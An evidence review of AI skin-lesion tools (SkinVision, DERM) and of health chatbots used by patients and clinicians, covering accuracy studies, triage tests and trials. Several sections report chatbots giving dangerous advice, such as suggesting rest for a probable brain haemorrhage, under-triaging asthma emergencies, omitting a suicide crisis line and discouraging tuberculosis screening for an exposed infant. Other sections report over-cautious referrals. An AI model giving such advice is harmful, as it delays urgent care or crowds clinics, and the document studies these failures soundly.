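Early studies of phone apps rarely involved the people who would use them. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of six apps. Users did not photograph their own moles at home in any of them. Clinicians or researchers took the pictures, or used stored ones of moles that surgeons had already removed. Most of the studies left out pictures the app could not read. One study excluded 45% of its lesions for this reason, even after up to five attempts at each.

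The share of cancers also depended on who chose the lesions. At a Dutch skin cancer day where visitors picked them, experts judged 8% of the readable ones to be cancer or precancer. In a Dutch hospital study where clinicians picked them, the figure was 32%.

The best results came from SkinVision, a Dutch app that rates a lesion's risk from a photograph. In the hospital study, its original version rated only 26% of cancers and precancers as high risk. A revised version caught 71%, and 80% when patients also answered questions about the lesion's texture, size and symptoms. With the questions, its specificity was 78%. The test included only 35 cancers and precancers, so these figures are uncertain.

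Based on the revised app's accuracy for melanoma, Freeman and colleagues calculated that if 30 of 1,000 adults had a melanoma, the app would miss 4 of the 30 and wrongly alarm more than 200 people. A later study put SkinVision's sensitivity at 95%, but 90 of its melanomas came from users whom the app had already warned, so that group could not include any melanoma the app had cleared. None of the nine studies in the review examined the most dangerous outcome, in which a patient with melanoma sees a low-risk result and decides not to see a doctor.

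In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults, and about 1% of them completed at least one check. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, matched 18,960 of these users with 56,880 non-users of similar age, sex, social status and medical history, then compared the two groups' insurance claims over a year.

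| People with a claim for | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer or precancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Benign moles and growths | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Unrelated skin problems | 5.3% | 4.9% |

For every 1,000 users, about 14 more people had a claim for cancer or precancer and about 42 more had one for a benign condition. The health system spent €2,567 for each additional person with cancer or precancer. Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly accurate app would have cost €1,119 per additional case, including treatment.

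The app may not have caused all of this difference. Matching cannot account for how much people worry about their skin, and those who worry most are probably the most likely to download a skin cancer app. Even users who received only low-risk results were about twice as likely as their matched non-users to have a claim for a benign growth. The claims also do not show how advanced the cancers were, so it is unclear whether the app led to earlier treatment.

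This test also included dermatologists, who reviewed every photograph and messaged the user within 48 hours if they disagreed with the app. They raised 2.8% of the low-risk results to high risk and lowered 34% of the high-risk ones. Without them, about 5,100 more photographs would have stayed rated high risk, many of them probably wrongly.

The study gives only indirect evidence about false reassurance. Among users with only low-risk results, 2.8% had a claim for skin cancer during the year, compared with 2.6% of their matched non-users, a difference that chance could explain. The claims do not identify the lesion, so some of these cancers may have been in spots the user never photographed.

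SkinVision did less well in a newer accuracy test, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022). Across 1,204 pigmented lesions, the app's AUC for detecting melanoma was between 0.62 and 0.72. Dermatologists caught 83% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 92.7% of the other lesions. A 2026 review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, concludes that the evidence still does not support using phone apps on their own to diagnose melanoma.

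### Doctors who see the AI's advice

Unlike most phone users, a doctor can form an opinion of a lesion before seeing the software's. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested how the two opinions combine. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Each participant diagnosed sets of 28 dermatoscope pictures, first alone and then with help from a neural network. They chose from seven diagnoses, three of which were cancers or precancers.

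Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network showed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Showing a single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, nor did showing similar pictures with known diagnoses. The probability of malignancy might still help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but that was not the task here.

The least experienced participants gained the most. They changed their first diagnosis in 26% of cases, compared with 15% for experts, and tended to accept contrary advice even when they had felt confident. Experts gained about 13 percentage points on cases where they were unsure and nothing on cases where they were confident, because they were usually already right about those.

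The researchers then gave 155 participants deliberately wrong advice by taking pictures that the network had diagnosed correctly and switching its probabilities to favour a random wrong answer. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the network's real advice and fell by 6.3 points with the false advice, which made participants at every level of experience do worse. The small fall suggests that most people rejected most of the bad advice. Only 14 participants had more than ten years' experience, too few to show whether experts resisted the false advice better than novices.

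A commentary, *Man, Machine, or Both* (2026), cites this experiment as showing that doctors and AI together did better than either alone, but that is true only of groups. The pooled answers of several people, combined with the network's, were right 81.0% of the time. Individuals with AI help scored 77.0%, about the same as the network's average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. A more recent test, in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), had a similar result. Its 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% with help from PanDerm, a newer model that scored 81% by itself.

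Cancer is also far more common in these tests than in a family doctor's practice. In Tschandl's study, 12 of the 28 pictures in each set showed a cancer or precancer. According to *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, AI help raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3 points. If 20 of 1,000 lesions were cancer, generalists with AI would catch about 6 more cancers and raise about 60 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile if a dermatologist can see the extra patients quickly. For specialists, sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and specificity did not fall.

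Specialists can still benefit from AI advice when they reconsider a difficult case. Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors pictures of lesions the doctors had previously treated in person, without telling them so. With the network's advice, the doctors switched from removing a benign lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions. They did not make more such switches for cancers.

For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. The clinicians thought that AI might help novices most, but that novices were also the least able to recognise its mistakes. Experienced clinicians mostly used it to check a decision they had already made. A general practitioner objected that "AI can't put the lesion into the context of the patient", meaning facts such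 as the patient's other moles and medical history.

### The same advice on light and dark skin

Pictures of rashes and other inflamed skin are harder to diagnose than the moles in Tschandl's study. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed 364 such pictures to physicians, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The pictures covered 46 diseases, among them Lyme disease, eczema and a skin lymphoma. The doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to use it.

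| First diagnosis correct, eight main diseases | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% |
| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% |

Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, with 47% of its suggestions correct overall. Its advice widened the gap by five points among primary-care doctors but did not widen it significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted primary-care doctors to consider diagnoses they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. A tool that is equally accurate for two groups of patients can therefore increase inequality between them, depending on which doctors use it.

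Wrong advice did less damage here than in Tschandl's study. Doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. This may overstate how well they resisted, because few of their first diagnoses were correct. The AI's mistakes were also ordinary ones rather than deliberate reversals. The doctors could see how often it failed because they learned the right answer after every picture, but doctors in clinics rarely get feedback that quickly.

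Doctors were also less likely to adopt the AI's suggestion as their first diagnosis when the button for doing so came last on the screen instead of first. Final accuracy was then 12 percentage points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care doctors.

### DERM in the National Health Service

In 2023–24, family doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS) sent more than 650,000 people for urgent skin cancer checks, and about 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day target for an answer. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so dermatologists spend much of their time on harmless lesions while patients with painful conditions such as severe psoriasis wait.

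DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to remove some of the harmless lesions from that queue. After the family doctor's referral, a trained nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes pictures with a phone fitted with a dermatoscope lens. DERM labels the lesion with its most likely type, or with the most serious type if it detects signs of more than one. A dermatologist reviews the pictures of every lesion it labels cancer or precancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice to seek help if the lesion changes.

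Hospitals can have a dermatologist check DERM's benign results, which the NHS calls a second read. In autonomous use, they skip that check, but a dermatologist still reviews everything DERM flags.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and tests. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allowed hospitals to use it for three years while they and the company collect more evidence. It permits autonomous use but requires a health professional's review for people with black or brown skin, and asks for regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged.

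NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that each new site consider starting with second reads for every patient, then move to autonomous use once staff are confident in how the tool works locally. Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their pictures.

In the evidence NICE considered, how DERM compared with dermatologists depended on whether they worked from pictures or saw patients in person. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from pictures caught 97%, while both correctly cleared similar shares of harmless lesions (73% and 72%). In another, DERM caught 96% of cancers and dermatologists who saw patients in person caught 94%, but DERM correctly cleared only 45% of harmless lesions, compared with 77% for the dermatologists. Chance could explain the differences in cancers caught, but not the second study's difference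 in harmless lesions cleared. That difference means DERM would save less work in a hospital where dermatologists already see patients promptly.

In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent review for NICE, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) combined the published results and found that DERM had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. Using DERM might let around half of patients avoid a dermatologist's assessment while missing a small number of cancers. They still consider the effect on patient care uncertain, and they found substantial resistance among patients and clinicians to using DERM without a dermatologist.

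### Missed cancers and avoided appointments since then

The newest figures come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics. The paper covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM caught 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas, 98.1% of 2,334 squamous cell carcinomas and 97.9% of 5,420 basal cell carcinomas, so it missed about 60 melanomas and 160 other cancers.

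The true number may be higher. About a fifth of the lesions had no confirmed outcome and were not counted. A lesion could count as benign without a biopsy if a dermatologist judged it harmless, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist dismissed would count as a correct result.

DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, so McLauchlan and colleagues write that autonomous use could prevent nearly nine in ten assessments of such lesions. This is a projection, because a dermatologist gave every lesion in the study a second read. DERM also cleared 23.7% of the lesions that biopsies showed to be benign, which the company presents as avoiding one in four unnecessary biopsies. But nobody knows before a biopsy whether such a lesion is benign or cancerous, and biopsies also revealed the cancers that DERM had cleared.

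NHS England expects DERM to take about 30% of cases off the urgent pathway, compared with Walton's estimate of half. Its figure is lower partly because about a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, which cannot assess lesions under hair or nails, on the palms and soles, or on moist surfaces such as the lips. Some patients DERM clears will also need a routine appointment for another skin condition, so taking them off the urgent pathway does not always save a dermatologist's time.

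### What the second read adds

NICE's reviewers estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98%. Among 1,000 suitable lesions, 60 of them cancers, about one cancer would be missed instead of three.

To catch those two cancers, a dermatologist would have to look at all of the roughly 620 lesions, out of 1,000, that DERM would clear at Walton's specificity. NICE reports that at the two hospital trusts in Thomas and colleagues (2023), *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. At that rate, 250 to 300 people would stay on the urgent pathway to find about two more cancers. This ratio is rough because the figures come from different studies, and dermatologists may keep some patients on the pathway for reasons other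 than cancer.

Dropping the second read may not save money overall. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, estimated that DERM with second reads returns £1.10 for every £1 spent, and that this could fall to £1.00 without them.

DERM probably does better than the phone apps mainly because of its software, the pictures and the choice of patients, rather than expert review. It already catches about 95% of cancers before a dermatologist looks, so review can add only a few percentage points. A family doctor has examined each lesion first, and trained staff take the picture and leave out kinds of lesion that DERM cannot assess.

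In another part of Tschandl's study, the network gave the right diagnosis for 76.2% of clinic pictures, but for only 53.9% of pictures that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own lesions. These people used dermatoscopes, so the magnifier alone was not enough to match the clinic result. Some of their pictures were poor, and some showed kinds of lesion that the network had not been trained on, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the photographer and how much from the lesions.

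Patients often sent several pictures, which made up for some of the loss. The network flagged 59% of the individual pictures of cancers and precancers, but it flagged at least one picture from 95% of the patients who had a cancer or precancer. It also flagged 41% of the patients who had neither. No one in this group had a melanoma, so the result doesn't show how well the network detects the cancer that matters most.

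Expert review had a different effect in the Dutch app, where dermatologists cancelled a third of the warnings and changed few of the reassuring results. Review may therefore help phone users most by preventing needless visits, but it does not help someone who photographs the wrong mole.

Review is also a less certain safeguard for people with dark skin, the one group for whom NICE requires it. In the two main comparative studies of DERM, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's later data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considers the numbers too small to be conclusive. A dermatologist may catch some of DERM's errors in these patients, but the dermatologists in Groh's experiment were less accurate on dark skin.

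## Medical chatbots used by the public without a clinician

Chatbots take any question about health, whereas skin apps answer one question about one photograph. Usually only the user checks the chatbot's answer. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day and that one in four users does so each week.

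Many people who ask chatbots about their health are deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which dealt with personal symptoms or an illness. Questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night.

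Triage is the decision about how urgently someone needs care. A chatbot under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triages when it recommends more urgent care than the person needs.

### What 1,298 people got from a chatbot

The most direct evidence on public use comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers wrote ten vignettes and asked participants to act as though they were the patient, at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Most participants completed two vignettes. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

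Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each vignette, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

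When given the full vignettes directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better at naming conditions (more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) and about the same on the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

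The models had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions. They were much worse at judging urgency, even without a user involved, so better communication could fix only part of that problem.

Participants may not have noticed that the chatbot had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes.

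### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

| Named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

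The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones vignette never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

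The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were in the UK.

The larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

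A few words can change a chatbot's advice, as two conversations with GPT-4o show. Both participants were given the same vignette about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain, and both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, which could kill the patient, according to Science News.

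Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But the difference between the messages matters medically, because a sudden onset is a sign of a very serious event, as the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out. The second participant had read about the sudden onset in the vignette but did not mention it. GPT-4o was still partly at fault, since a stiff neck is also a warning sign and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

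### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their vignettes. The models mostly scored above the usual 60% pass mark, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching vignette right.

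Whoever writes an exam question knows the answer, includes the facts needed to reach it, and lists the options. The model does not have to identify missing information, and no patient has to understand the reply.

Another common test uses a second LLM to play the patient, and the team ran 300 such conversations with GPT-4o in that role. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right level of care in 57.3%, better than the human participants on both. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients and the human participants did well at naming conditions on different vignettes. A likely reason is that an LLM has medical knowledge of which symptoms matter, even when it is instructed to act as if it has none.

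The human participants were also acting as patients. Real patients feel their symptoms rather than read about them, but they may be frightened or confused, so they could do better or worse than these participants.

The models are also old. When the results appeared in February 2026, ChatGPT was already using GPT-5.2. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

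### A chatbot that interviews the user

Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions, and a chatbot can be told to do the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google team's test of this with people describing their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American Fitbit app users completed a conversation with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the questions doctors learn to ask (when the symptom started, where it hurts, what makes it worse) or questions the model chose.

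The team counted a result as accurate if the diagnosis the user later reported was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four versions that asked for more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with the doctors' questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

Doctors who read the same conversations and listed possible diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot. The comparison was not quite fair, because the doctors could not ask their own questions.

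Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers had no medical records to check those diagnoses against. The study also did not test whether users could tell which of the five suggestions was right, or whether they sought suitable care. Bean's participants chose badly when given only about two suggestions, so a better interview may not be enough. SymptomAI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have also replaced.

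### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Users can give it their medical records and data from wellness apps. OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes, in pairs that described the same patient with and without details such as test results. They submitted each vignette in 16 variants, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as lacking insurance. ChatGPT Health had to end each of its 960 responses with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to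 the emergency room now).

The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could safely have monitored at home.

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, covering only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In a separate set of four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses.

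The figure therefore points to a weakness with patients who are getting worse but do not yet look desperately ill, and is not an estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses in general. In the asthma case, the chatbot treated the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, although the test results indicated that their breathing was beginning to fail.

Extra information could also make ChatGPT Health less safe. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) explains that the product is supposed to display a crisis line when a user is at high risk of suicide. For one patient who had a suicide method in mind, it displayed the line in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs.

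### How much came from the format of the test

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals. The test prompts told the chatbot to rely only on the message and to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the study, measured how much such rules matter. The researchers ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. When a model answered in its own words, two other LLMs converted its main recommendation into a single-letter answer.

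| Question and answer | Right level of care, 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and answer rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in the model's own words | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, answer in the model's own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The rate of under-triage for the same patient's message was 50% or 21%, depending on how the models had to answer. None of the under-triaged answers behind the 50% figure told the patient to stay at home. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they could not check. The LLM judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours because they ignored the conditional advice to go to the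 emergency room.

The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation fixes the problem, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this is not true in general.

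Their results show that the 52% figure depends heavily on the design of the test, but they do not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. The team could not test the product itself because it was unavailable in their region. In every format, most models also under-triaged the asthma case that lacked test results, although the doctor who audited the answers did not think the emergency room was the only acceptable choice for that patient.

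The free-text answers are also closer to what a patient would read. A plan with several conditional steps is reasonable advice for someone who has a ketone meter, understands the instructions and follows them. Bean's study gives reason to doubt that most users would pick out the part that matters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a better test, in which the chatbot asks its questions and receives answers before anyone scores its advice.

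### Newer models with full and partial information

Recent chatbots seldom miss emergencies when they have all the facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors across all levels of urgency, 97% were too cautious. Some of these errors were debatable, because two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time.

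The messages in that test had a median length of 564 words, and each contained everything needed for the decision. Few worried people write that much or know what to include.

Hua and colleagues revealed each patient's story in up to three steps and classified what 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, told the patient to do at each one. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do raised this to 33.5%. Without that instruction, average accuracy on the publicly released cases was 46.5% across all steps and 59.2% at the last step, when the patient had disclosed everything. Some of this difference may be because the last step had a different mix of correct answers.

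A reply could include questions but still fail by putting them too late. When a user wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 gave advice on sitting down and drinking water, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and only then its questions, which a dizzy person might never reach.

The short instruction also made GPT-5.5 more cautious. It failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, down from 15.7%, but told people to see a professional in 56.9% of cases where that was unnecessary or premature, up from 43.1%. These figures are approximate, because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified all the replies, and a length limit cut some replies short.

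Other 2026 tests found similar weaknesses. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians rated two triage chatbots highest for communicating with patients and summarising the case, and lowest for asking enough questions, reaching the right diagnosis and recommending the right care. Their ratings of how the chatbots dealt with patients barely correlated with laypeople's ratings, so users' satisfaction is not good evidence that the advice is safe.

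Current models therefore seem to lack facts about the patient more often than they lack medical knowledge. More knowledge will not help a model that answers before it has those facts, but asking more questions might. Some users also cannot judge the answer. A clinical officer (a health worker who diagnoses and treats patients without being a doctor) can examine the patient and compare the findings with GPT-4o's suggestions, but a parent at home usually cannot.

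The chatbot's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed. This may have improved somewhat since then. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models had to seek information about the patient, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated the urgency. A chatbot could refer the user to a person when its confidence is low.

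### Advice in real conversations

Vignettes cannot show how often chatbots give bad advice in ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories collected from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories, from December 2022 to February 2026, included 15,555 health conversations. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies.

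About one in five conversations were rated high-risk. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information, 33% to 40% for questions about symptoms, and 40% to 48% for questions about an existing condition and its care.

One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

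The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This does not prove that the newer models gave worse advice, because each conversation took the score of its worst reply, which gave longer conversations more chances to count as high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer.

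When the judge also had access to what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the apparently safe conversations as high-risk. For example, exercise advice that suits most people can be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. However, ChatGPT may not always have had access to those earlier conversations when it replied.

No clinician rated the full set of conversations, and the researchers do not know whether anyone was harmed. The volunteers also did not represent their countries' populations. The results are better evidence of which questions are risky than of how many people chatbots harm.

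### What people would do without a chatbot

A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that people's growing reliance on chatbots reflects poor access to care more than a preference for the technology, according to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). Chatbots cost little or nothing and are available at night and in places with few clinicians. Even an imperfect answer may be useful to someone who would otherwise have no advice.

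The usual alternative to a chatbot is a web search. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as often fragmented and hard for laypeople to judge, and notes that search results can give prominence to severe or unlikely illnesses. Older symptom checkers were not very accurate either. Breda and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 23 of them, in which the correct diagnosis was listed first in only 34% of tests.

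*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the NHS's online symptom checker on ten vignettes, five of them emergencies. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS tool rated one as less urgent than it was. The chatbots were sometimes too cautious with the other five cases, all of which the NHS tool classified correctly. Ten vignettes are too few to show which is safer.

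Bean's study is stronger evidence because it randomised real people. It found no advantage for chatbots over the sources people already used. The result might be different now that models are newer and search results include more AI-written summaries.

Public use is easiest to justify for general health information, where the risk was lowest in real conversations and a mistake is less likely to delay urgent care. It is harder to justify when someone is deciding whether symptoms can wait. The Mount Sinai researchers advise people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot. More cautious chatbots would miss fewer emergencies, but they would also send more people to clinics that are already full, or that those people cannot reach or afford.

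## Chatbots used by doctors and clinical officers

The evidence that chatbots help clinicians is mixed, although the same model ought to be more useful in a clinic than at home because clinicians can check its advice against the patient in front of them. On written cases, chatbots have improved doctors' answers in some trials and made no difference in others. In Kenya, a tool that runs on GPT-4o improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly improve patients' health.

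### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. It randomised 50 doctors to diagnose vignettes using either their usual online resources or those resources plus GPT-4. For each vignette, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The raters who scored the answers did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

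The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Sánchez points out that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same vignettes, so the doctors in the GPT-4 group had access to much better answers than they gave. Goh's team suggested that these doctors wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but did not test either explanation.

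GPT-4 was more helpful for deciding what to do for the patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors and five vignettes, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They also took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

### A version built for collaboration

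In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better design could close the gap between the doctors and the model. They reused Goh's vignettes and scoring with 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They kept GPT-4 but gave it detailed instructions for working with a doctor.

The doctors no longer had to decide what to ask, because they pasted in the whole vignette and the model had every fact from the start. Its instructions were to work out its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's, and show both in a table with the evidence for and against each. The doctor could then question the model before giving a final answer. One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, while the other wrote their answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

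| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders beat the usual resources, and the difference between them could be due to chance. So could the AI's lead over the doctors who used it, partly because the AI's score rests on only 30 answers. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to its median.) The design brought doctors up to about the AI's level, but on these cases they added nothing measurable to the AI's own performance. They had little room to add anything, because in a vignette somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests.

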